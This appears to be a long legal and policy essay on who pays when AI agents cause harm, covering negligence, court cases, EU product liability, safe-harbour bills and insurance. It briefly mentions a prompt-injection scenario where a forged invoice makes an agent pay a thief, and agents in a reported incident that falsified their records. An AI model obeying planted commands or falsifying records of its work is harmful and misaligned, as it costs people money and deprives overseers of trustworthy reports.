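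For agents, *P*, the probability of failure, may be unknown. After 900 clean tests, an agent's failure rate could plausibly be anything from zero to one in 300. If each failure costs 3,000 euros, the expected loss is between zero and 10 euros per task. A court couldn't determine from these tests whether the deployer should have spent 5 euros per task to prevent those failures. Courts relied on building codes, licensed engineers and a long record of accidents to decide what a careful builder does, but they have little of this for agents. Until they have more, companies and users will both find it hard to predict who would win a case.

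### Who owns an agent?

New York City's building department can name the owner who is ultimately responsible for a building. An AI agent has no obvious equivalent of that owner, because the developer, the deployer and the user control different parts of it. If a hidden command in a forged invoice makes a shopkeeper's agent change a supplier's bank details and pay a thief, it is unclear which of the three should answer for the loss.

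| Party | What it controls | What it might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training | Made the model better at ignoring commands in documents |
| Deployer | The choice of model, standing instructions, tools, limits and logs | Blocked changes to bank details until a person had confirmed them |
| User | The accounts the agent can reach and how closely someone checks its work | Withheld permission to make payments |

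The deployer is usually the closest to an owner, because it chooses the model, decides what the agent can do, receives complaints from many customers and can switch the agent off. But the shopkeeper who connected the bank account is both a tenant, who depends on work others did out of sight, and an owner, who decided what the agent could reach. The supplier who goes unpaid had no say in that decision.

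Harm may also start between agents, as on the construction projects Samsami describes, where one agent uses another's mistaken output as established fact. Each agent may have a competent person in charge of it, but none of these people can see the error pass from one agent to the other. The model licensing law for American engineers reduces this risk by requiring the engineer in "responsible charge" of a project to have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, and to be able to answer questions about the decisions made. No general rule requires a deployer to name such a person for an agent.

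It therefore makes sense to let an injured person sue any party whose fault contributed to the harm, and leave those parties to divide the damages among themselves. Otherwise the supplier would have to work out which of three companies' decisions mattered most before getting any money.

### Rulings and statutes so far

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could book a flight and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It told a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest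 and fees. It also found that he had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another.

The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But Air Canada's failed argument would be no better if the chatbot had booked the flight. California has since ruled out that argument. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm or that somebody else was at fault. Connecticut has a narrower rule, in force since October 2026, that stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

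*Mobley v. Workday* may decide how much responsibility falls on the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening platform. The employers rejected every application, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent* that American employment law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, which here means a person or firm acting on its behalf. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but allowed claims that its software had a discriminatory effect. She reasoned that, as Mobley described it, the software took part in decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, and that the law doesn't distinguish between handing such work to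 a person and to a program.

In June 2026 the judge let most of the challenged claims against Workday continue. The company must face a claim that its software penalizes signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. California law can apply to applicants outside California because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. Workday denies wrongdoing and told reporters that its technology looks only at job qualifications, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

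No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination claim, and in November Workday asked the judge to make them sue separately. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the company's argument that it made none of the hiring decisions and that, for the overwhelming majority of these people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The judge will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. Workday's point about evidence would be a problem for many affected people, who often can't tell whether an agent handled their case. The tenant, for example, might learn only from a lawsuit that software had sorted the message about the socket.

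Chang proposes that liability should follow the power to decide. A company that supplies a searchable database of applicants has provided a tool, while one whose software rejects people before any human sees their applications has taken over part of the employer's job. If the software only recommends, liability depends on whether recruiters consider its advice or almost always accept it. Chang uses the same test to explain *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. ChatGPT had produced false statements about a man, but the journalist using it realized within about 90 minutes that they were false, so the journalist was still the one deciding.

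In support, Chang cites Judge Lin's rulings, California's October 2025 employment regulations and the latest complaint by Mobley's lawyers as three independent drafters reaching the same conclusion. They are less independent than Chang suggests, because California finalized its regulations after the July 2024 ruling and the lawyers are arguing for their client. The test is still useful. Under it, the company behind the landlord's repair agent has taken over a decision if nobody reads the messages the agent marks as routine. But the tenant couldn't simply use the *Mobley* theory, which rests on the wording of employment statutes.

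### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has gone further by applying strict product liability to software. The rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of Directive 2024/2853.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats AI systems as products even when customers use them over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The company that makes the agent is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component, which would probably include the model's developer. An injured person can claim full compensation from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative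 in the EU can be liable too. No contract can exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person, so the directive guarantees victims a minimum level of protection, as *Javins* did for tenants.

Several provisions make it easier to prove a defect in a system that nobody can fully explain. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

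These rules would help the tenant, who could not afford an investigation like METR's at OpenAI. But they may not be enough if the records are poor. Some of the agents in that incident falsified their records, and a deployer that kept no logs would have nothing to disclose. The preamble extends the presumption to products without logging, but only where the law required logging. Logging is also part of AIUC-1, but that standard is voluntary, so failing to meet it wouldn't trigger the presumption.

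If a weakness made an agent less safe than the public could expect, its maker must pay in full for the harm, even if a criminal exploited that weakness by planting a malicious instruction. The maker also remains responsible for its own updates and for failing to supply necessary security updates while it still controls the software. An agent first sold in 2025 can come under the new rules if a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product. A new model might be such a change if it altered the agent's performance in ways the maker hadn't foreseen and added to the risk.

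The directive leaves out most of the losses that agents are likely to cause in ordinary use:

| Person | Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Money paid for a hotel that doesn't exist | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Traveller | Private files that the agent deleted | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| Shopkeeper | Corrupted business accounts | No, because the data were for professional use |
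| Supplier | An invoice paid to a thief | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Tenant | Burns and burnt furniture | Yes, if a defect in the agent caused them |

So the tenant, who never chose the agent, has the best claim, which is reasonable given how much harm a fire can do. The tenant would still have to show that the agent's mistake caused the fire. The landlord is probably not the agent's manufacturer, so a claim against the landlord would rest on ordinary housing law.

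National differences also matter, because the directive takes effect through each country's own law. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws by mid-August 2026 and that eight other countries had published bills. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December.

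Countries also disagree about whether makers should be liable for defects that nobody could have discovered. The directive normally excuses a maker if the most advanced scientific knowledge available couldn't have revealed the defect. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have kept this defence, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out. The defence could be important for AI, since developers often can't predict what a model will do. But the European Parliament and Council wrote in the directive's preamble that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. The defence looks weak for prompt injection, because developers have known about the general vulnerability for years, even though they may not have known the exact wording that hijacked their agent.

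### Terms of service and losses of money

The traveller and the shopkeeper mostly risk losing money, and courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. If a careless driver blocks a tunnel, thousands of people may lose an hour's pay, and courts have hesitated to make one driver liable to all of them. Exceptions include the negligent misstatement in *Moffatt*. But a customer who has lost money usually has to rely on a contract that the company wrote.

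The US consumer terms of the leading developers gave users very little protection in 2025. OpenAI offered its services without warranties and capped its total liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's cap was similar but counted only six months. A traveller who paid $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, however much money the agent had lost. Anthropic also told users not to rely on its systems' outputs or actions without checking them independently.

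A company that sells a service for $20 has some reason to limit its liability. It can't know whether a user will ask its agent to book a bus or move a pension, and unlimited liability would make cautious users pay for the risks of reckless ones. But telling users to check everything is hard to reconcile with selling an agent that acts while they sleep, just as a landlord who advertised a flat as ready to live in could hardly expect tenants to test the foundations.

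Under EU and UK consumer law, such terms don't bind a consumer if they are unfair, and OpenAI has separate terms for Europe. British law also lets courts strike out unreasonable limits in some standard contracts between businesses, which might help the shopkeeper. But a judge decides what is unfair or unreasonable, so users can't know beforehand how much protection they have, and few will go to court over a lost hotel deposit to find out.

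In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made fault-based claims easier by helping claimants get evidence and link a company's fault to what its AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But that act mainly sets out what companies must do, and a fine for breaking it wouldn't refund the traveller.

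The debate also concerns harm that agents cause before anyone sells them. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, describes politicians' concern that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when developers run harmful experiments. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model, and the company couldn't have used the new product rules because they compensate only natural persons.

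### When the user is at fault

A user's own carelessness can reduce or defeat a claim. Many legal systems divide the loss according to blame, so a court that held the traveller 25% responsible would cut a 3,000-euro award to 2,250 euros. The new EU directive also lets courts reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, for example by negligently failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

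Users are most clearly at fault when they give an agent more power than it needs. A shopkeeper who wants invoices entered has no reason to let the agent make payments, and has a weak claim if they ignored a warning about this. Failing to notice the agent's mistakes is harder to judge. If the software presents 600 entries a day for approval, Samsami's point about the limits of human review suggests that the fault lies largely with whoever designed the process. The EU directive also counts some foreseeable inattention as normal use, so a company that knows people click "approve" without reading should design for that.

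The user may also have to answer to other people. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, computer programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. A traveller whose agent books the wrong week will probably still owe the hotel. US rules limit a consumer's losses from unauthorized electronic transfers, but generally not when the consumer gave the card or password to the person who made them. It is unclear how this exception applies to an AI agent, and a bank might use it to refuse a refund.

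Likewise, the shopkeeper still owes the supplier for the goods after the agent has paid a thief. The landlord also remains responsible for repairs. New York's courts treat the duty to keep an apartment building in good repair as non-delegable, so an owner can hire someone to do the work but is still responsible for it. A court would probably treat a message to the landlord's repair agent as notice to the landlord, who chose to receive reports that way. Otherwise, a landlord could avoid notice of any danger by having software read the messages.

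### Fault or strict liability?

Because carelessness is so hard to prove, some lawyers and politicians want AI companies to pay for harm even when no one has proved it. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison works well for an agent that plainly malfunctions, but less well for one that makes a defensible choice that turns out badly. For example, a travel agent who books a sensible connection isn't at fault if the first flight is late and the traveler misses the second.

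Strict liability also affects how much companies use a risky technology, as the economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980. Suppose the repair agent saves the landlord 20 euros per flat each year and costs 5 euros to run with reasonable care, but still causes tenants an average of 25 euros more harm than a person reading the messages would. Under negligence, the careful landlord gains 15 euros and the tenants bear the extra 25. Under strict liability, the landlord would have to pay for that harm, would lose 10 euros per flat by using the agent, and would go back to employing a person.

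If a bookkeeper carelessly pays the wrong account, the employer answers for the mistake. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, a court may find that nobody was careless, because the agent isn't a person and the company took reasonable precautions. Businesses could then reduce their liability by replacing people with software. Courts could close this gap without full strict liability by asking whether the agent's act would have been negligent if an employee had done it. The tribunal in *Moffatt* did something close to this when it held that the airline had a duty to make sure its chatbot's statements were accurate.

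Supporters of fault-based liability worry most about small companies. Januschewsky, who is about to release a home-made email app written with an AI coding tool, points out that one-person businesses will face the same liability without fault as a kettle manufacturer. A large developer can spread a big claim over millions of customers, but a small one might have to close. The EU directive gives small software makers limited relief by letting a manufacturer that uses their software agree not to recover its losses from them. The injured person can still sue either company, which seems right because the injury is just as serious when a small company causes it.

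Chang answers a similar objection about hiring software suppliers by noting that staffing agencies have faced liability for decades without collapsing, and that suppliers and employers already divide such risks by contract. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a staffing agency doesn't make the same mistake for thousands of clients at once. Strict liability might also keep useful agents off the market if their makers paid for every harm but earned only a small part of the benefit. For example, a booking agent could be too expensive to sell even if it made fewer mistakes than people do.

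These objections have less force when the victim is an affected person. The traveller can compare agents, choose a cheaper one and accept more risk, but the tenant can do none of this and gets no share of the landlord's savings. Strict liability for physical harm to such people therefore seems justified, and the EU directive comes close to it where a defect caused the harm. For users who lose money, a fault rule could be fair if companies couldn't remove it in the small print. Lawmakers could set a minimum protection that no contract may reduce, such as a refund when an agent spends more than its stated limit or uses a tool its user had switched off. The traveller could prove either failure from a bank statement or a log, without explaining how the model works.

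## Liability of inspectors, and whether insurance can pay

If the small firm behind the shopkeeper's bookkeeping agent goes bankrupt, a right to a refund is worth little, and the shopkeeper may seek compensation from whoever certified the agent or from an insurer. Owners and occupants of defective buildings have tried both for decades.

### Suing the building department

In much of the United States, someone hurt in a badly inspected building usually can't recover damages from the city that inspected it, because under the public duty doctrine inspectors owe their duty to the public as a whole. In *Hoffert v. Owatonna Inn Towne Motel* (1972), the claimants argued after a motel fire that the city had issued a permit for work that broke the building code. Minnesota's supreme court rejected the claim against the city, reasoning that building inspections are not an insurance policy for each building.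 Florida's supreme court reached the same result in *Trianon Park Condominium Association v. City of Hialeah* (1985), which involved the owners of flats with leaking roofs.

Courts make some exceptions, for example when an official gave someone a specific assurance and that person relied on it. Wisconsin's supreme court rejected the doctrine altogether in 1976. The doctrine's defenders argue that taxpayers would otherwise pay for builders' mistakes and that cities might inspect less. An American who relied on a government test of an AI agent would probably face similar obstacles.

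English law also protects councils, at least when the loss is financial. In *Murphy v. Brentwood District Council* (1991), a council had approved a faulty design for a house's concrete foundation, relying on engineers who had missed the errors. The foundation cracked, and the owner sold the house for £35,000 less than it would have been worth in sound condition. The House of Lords held that the council didn't have to compensate him, because a defect found before it hurts anyone only makes the house less valuable, and the council had no duty to protect him from that loss. The judges left open whether a council could be liable for an injury.

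New Zealand took the opposite view. *Invercargill City Council v. Hamlin* (1996) concerned a house whose foundations a council inspector had wrongly approved in the 1970s. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, let the owner recover damages from the council. It accepted that New Zealanders had long relied on council inspectors and seldom hired their own engineers.

The rule became very expensive. From the 1990s, builders put up tens of thousands of homes whose cladding let in water and whose timber frames rotted. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that about 42,000 homes were affected and that the total cost would be NZ$11.3 billion. An owner could collect the full award from any party at fault. Many builders had closed their companies, so councils often paid the builders' share as well as their own. Private certifiers, who had competed with the councils, went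 out of business when insurers stopped covering leaky buildings. In 2025 the government announced plans to make each party pay only for its own share of the fault. That would be fairer to councils, but a homeowner whose builder had closed would lose the builder's share unless insurance covered it.

### Private certifiers and unlimited liability

Private certifiers have less protection when someone is physically hurt. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), the claimant sued Underwriters Laboratories over injuries from an exploding fire extinguisher whose design it had tested and approved. A federal court in Delaware refused to dismiss the claim, so it could go to trial, but did not decide whether Underwriters Laboratories had been careless. A certifier that checks a product's safety for a manufacturer may owe a duty of care to the people who use it, even without a contract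 between them.

The rule is much stricter on people who sue over lost money, largely because of Judge Cardozo, who had widened manufacturers' liability in *MacPherson*. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), accountants had certified a balance sheet that put a rubber importer's net worth at about $1 million when it was insolvent. They supplied 32 copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. Ultramares lent the importer money and lost much of it. Cardozo held that the accountants were not liable to Ultramares for carelessness, because allowing such claims would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Ultramares could still sue for fraud, which can include certifying accounts without genuinely believing they are right. Many American courts have since let a limited group of people sue for carelessness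 if the auditor knew they would receive the report.

Cardozo's worry applies strongly to AI agents. Suppose an auditor charges $300,000 to examine an agent and misses a fault that costs each of 100,000 shopkeepers $3,000. The total loss is $300 million, a thousand times the fee. Few firms would accept that risk, and those that did might have too little money to pay. But if the auditor owes the shopkeepers nothing, it has much less reason to look hard for faults. Capping liability at some multiple of the fee would be a reasonable compromise, provided the cap didn't protect reckless or dishonest auditors.

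### The certifier that missed the wrong gel

French courts have spent years deciding what a certifier owes to people it never met. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with an unauthorized silicone gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had given PIP the certification it needed to sell them. TÜV checked PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. About 30,000 women in France and tens of thousands abroad had the implants.

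TÜV's job was mainly to assess PIP's quality system and documents, and PIP had deceived it. In 2017, the European Union's Court of Justice found that such a certifier has no general duty of surveillance but must act on signs that a device might break the rules (Wery, 2017, *Dispositif médical non conforme*). A German court dismissed one woman's claim against TÜV later that year.

The French judges found such signs in PIP's accounts. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that PIP had bought far too little authorized gel for the number of implants it made, and that the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence called the mismatch obvious. In 2004 PIP bought no authorized gel, according to *Arrêt n° 301 FS-B* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. An auditor could similarly compare the number of tasks an AI agent completed with the developer's bills for the model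 the agent supposedly used.

The Aix court cleared TÜV in 2015, but the Cour de cassation overturned that ruling. The appeal court in Paris then held TÜV liable only from September 2006, Le Quotidien du Médecin reports. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation definitively confirmed TÜV's liability and rejected the 2006 start date, because PIP's purchases had been suspicious before then. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two further rulings, from January and June 2024, which held that a certifier can be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections that could have revealed the defect.

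The payments helped claimants but came slowly. In February 2021 the Aix court ordered TÜV to pay 3,000 euros to each successful claimant. Two years later, it awarded 13 women an average of 16,555 euros, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). The fraud had come to light 13 years earlier.

In its 2021 ruling, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted 13,456 claims but rejected 6,205 because the documents didn't show that the women had the certified model, according to its press release *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). A shopkeeper suing an AI auditor could have the same problem if the bookkeeping agent had changed models several times and nobody had kept a signed record of which version made the payment.

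*French PIP/TÜV decision*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, warns certifiers that a manufacturer's fraud may be no defence if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it. The same rule is sensible for auditors of AI agents, because if any lie from the company could excuse an auditor, the auditor would have little reason to check the company's claims.

### Trading certification for legal protection

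Some legislators have proposed a "safe harbour" that would protect companies from lawsuits if an approved private organization has checked their AI. The original version of the best-known proposal, California's SB 813, gave the makers and users of certified AI a defence against claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses that version and gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer.

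The certifying organization would have risked losing only its official status. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of these organizations and thought only a handful were likely to qualify. After the committee's criticism, the bill's author replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could try to rebut.

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, after the presumption had also been removed. Under the final text, as given in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court must treat an audit that follows a recognized standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued for something close to this in 2025, pointing out that courts already consider whether a company followed good standards.

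The scheme is voluntary and takes effect in January 2027. A state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for "independent verification organizations", so no company can yet cite an audit by one. These organizations may accept payment from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. CalMatters reports that the state can remove auditors who break its rules and refer them to the attorney general. Neither step compensates the people who relied on those auditors.

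A bill in Ohio would give companies much more protection. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, courts would presume that a company was not liable for an injury if a licensed organization had verified its AI against the risk that caused it. To overcome this presumption, the injured person would need clear and convincing evidence that the injury was caused by misconduct such as recklessness, misleading the verifier or hiding a new risk. The bill's list of misconduct does not include ordinary carelessness. The bill was still in a House committee in late May 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*.

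The Ohio presumption covers claims for personal injury and property damage, but not purely financial losses. It would therefore do the most harm to people like the tenant with the sparking socket.

### Would a safe harbour make people safer?

The main argument for a safe harbour is that companies won't pay for good audits unless they get something in return. Suppose a company's agents cause $3 million of harm a year, but victims recover only a quarter of it because carelessness is hard to prove. An audit that would prevent a third of the harm costs $300,000 but would save the company only $250,000 in damages, so the company doesn't buy it. If certification brought complete immunity, the company would save $750,000 and would buy the audit. The victims would also be slightly better off, bearing $2 million of losses instead of $2.25 million.

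The result depends on how well the audit works. If it prevented only a tenth of the harm, the company would still buy it for the immunity, but the victims would bear $2.7 million in harm. In general, complete immunity helps victims only if the audit prevents a larger share of the harm than they could have recovered in court. Nobody knows what share of the harm any current audit of AI agents prevents.

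The calculation also assumes that the company is as careful after certification as before. A company that discovered a new fault a month later would no longer risk damages for leaving it unfixed. The Senate committee warned of a "check-the-box" approach for this reason. The company would also prefer the most lenient organization that could grant immunity, since it benefits from the immunity however little the audit achieves.

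In a discussion on Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball's AI policy newsletter, supporters of a safe harbour reply that a state could revoke a lenient certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every company it had certified. But such a drastic penalty would be hard to use. The discussion describes serious downsides for the state, which might hesitate to expose dozens of careful companies to liability to punish one bad audit.

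Another argument for immunity is that the threat of liability doesn't deter companies from causing catastrophes. A start-up that would go bankrupt after a $100 million judgment has no further reason to fear a $10 billion one. Immunity doesn't solve this weakness, and it would also remove the threat for ordinary losses, which a company could pay for and has good reason to prevent. California's final law keeps that threat and gives companies some reason to seek an audit, though a much weaker one than immunity would have been.

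### What insurance can do

Even a strong legal claim only helps victims if somebody can pay it. When Champlain Towers South collapsed, the residents' association had about $18 million in liability insurance for 98 deaths. The families settled for about $1 billion. About half of that was paid on behalf of a security company that had a guard in the building, though the company denied wrongdoing. Victims of a small software company's agent might not find another defendant with that much money.

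Insurers also have a reason to prevent harm, because they lose money when it happens. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began business in 1866, when boilers often exploded, and sent engineers to inspect the ones it insured. An insurer could similarly charge more for a bookkeeping agent that can change a supplier's bank details without a person's approval, or refuse to cover it. If requiring approval cut the expected loss from 1,000 to 400 euros a year, the insurer could offer a discount of up to 600 euros, and the shopkeeper would see what the precaution was worth without understanding the model.

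To set such prices, an insurer needs records of past losses. If 5 out of 1,000 insured agents each cause a loss of 100,000 euros in a year, the best estimate of the yearly risk is 0.5%. But the true risk could plausibly be between about 0.16% and 1.2%, so a fair premium, before the insurer's costs, could be anywhere from about 160 to 1,200 euros. More years of data would narrow this range for a building, but an agent's older data may come from a model that is no longer in use.

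In the Hyperdimensional discussion, supporters of a safe harbour argue that insurers stay away because nobody can estimate these risks, and that only wider use will produce the data. One critic replies that if insurers can't tell how likely an agent is to cause harm, it is hard to see how a certifier could know enough to justify immunity.

### Ten thousand failures at once

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because then many customers' premiums pay for a few customers' losses. Suppose one insurer covers 10,000 buildings in different places, each with a 1% chance a year of a 100,000-euro loss. Another covers 10,000 deployments of agents built on a single model, each with the same chance of the same loss. The loss comes from a fault in the model, so in any year either all the deployments suffer it or none do.

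| | 10,000 buildings that fail separately | 10,000 deployments that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | €10 million | €10 million |
| Ordinary year | About 80 to 120 losses, or €8–12 million | No losses |
| One year in a hundred | About 124 losses or more, or at least €12.4 million | 10,000 losses, or €1 billion |

If the insurer of the buildings charges 1,300 euros a year per building, it collects 13 million euros a year, and its losses will exceed that in only about one year in 600. The insurer of the agents could charge the same and make a profit for decades, but it would be 987 million euros short in the year the model failed. It can't rely on saving earlier profits to cover the shortfall, because the model might fail in the first year.

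The insurer could raise the 987 million euros from investors beforehand. If they wanted an extra return of 5% a year for risking their money, this would cost about 49 million euros annually, or 4,900 euros per deployment. The premium would have to be nearly 6,000 euros to cover both this cost and the average loss of 1,000 euros.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Some failures come from one deployer's tools or one user's permissions, while others affect every agent that uses a model. But even if there were only a 0.1% chance a year that all 10,000 deployments would fail, the insurer would need about a billion euros to be sure of paying. European rules generally require insurers to hold enough capital for all but the worst year in 200, so an insurer could comply and still be unable to pay if they did.

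Buildings sometimes fail together too, as in Hurricane Andrew, which bankrupted several insurers in Florida. Insurers manage this risk by covering many regions and by buying their own insurance, called reinsurance, from companies that cover both Florida storms and Japanese earthquakes. Insuring agents in many countries helps much less if they all use the same model. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world within hours. Most of the agents in the survey by Staufer and colleagues rely on a few companies' models, so a bad model update could have a similar reach.

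Insurers can reduce the danger by limiting how many customers they cover on any one model, or by requiring deployers to introduce new versions gradually. Limits on what an agent can do help even more. If each agent could lose at most 3,500 euros before anyone noticed, as in the booking example, a failure of all 10,000 in the same week would cost 35 million euros, which an ordinary insurer could afford. Spending limits make an agent easier to insure as well as safer to use, but they don't limit the harm from leaked medical records or an unanswered message about a dangerous socket.

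### Exclusions and new policies

Insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage as well as for harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not absorb thousands of losses caused at once by a single AI provider's mistake.

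If a landlord's liability policy excludes generative AI, the tenant could be worse off than before the landlord bought the agent. The policy would normally cover the landlord if an employee forgot an urgent message and a fire followed. If an agent filed the message as routine, the insurer might refuse to pay. The landlord would still be liable, but might not have the money to compensate the tenant.

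Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did when first assessed, for example if its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The policy does not cover the 5% of errors that were already expected.

AIUC sells insurance for AI agents and uses its AIUC-1 tests to help decide which agents to insure. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced that it had obtained insurance based on its AIUC-1 certification. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares AIUC's conflicts of interest with those of the credit-rating agencies before 2008, whose customers were the companies they rated.

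The rating agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by thousands of mortgages, partly because they underestimated how many borrowers would default together. A participant in the Hyperdimensional discussion who works in mortgage finance adds that bad loans can look sound for years, until a recession. Unlike the rating agencies, AIUC would pay for some of its mistakes. But years of low claims would be weak evidence that it could survive if many of the agents it had certified failed together.

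These policies mainly protect the companies that buy them. Liability insurance pays an injured person only if the company is liable, and only up to the policy's limit. Governments could require deployers to carry it, as they do drivers, but a whole trade can close down if insurers refuse to sell the compulsory insurance, as happened to New Zealand's private certifiers.

### Paying for the largest losses

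In the American nuclear industry, by contrast, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the operator of a large plant to carry the maximum private insurance available, currently about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. Together these sources provide roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care whether the others are safe.

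The act also limits the industry's total liability, which makes it a kind of safe harbour. In return, the industry has to provide a large fund, and after a serious accident victims can often claim without proving that anyone was careless. The original version of SB 813 and the Ohio bill offer protection to companies that get a certificate, but provide no fund for the people whose claims they restrict.

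Leading AI developers could form a similar pool to cover failures of a model that many deployers share. They would have to agree on how to divide the cost, since one company's agents may only answer questions while another's move money. The pool could also run out, and Congress would then have to decide whether taxpayers should pay the rest. But for losses within the pool's limit, the shopkeeper would no longer depend on the small accounting-software company being able to pay.
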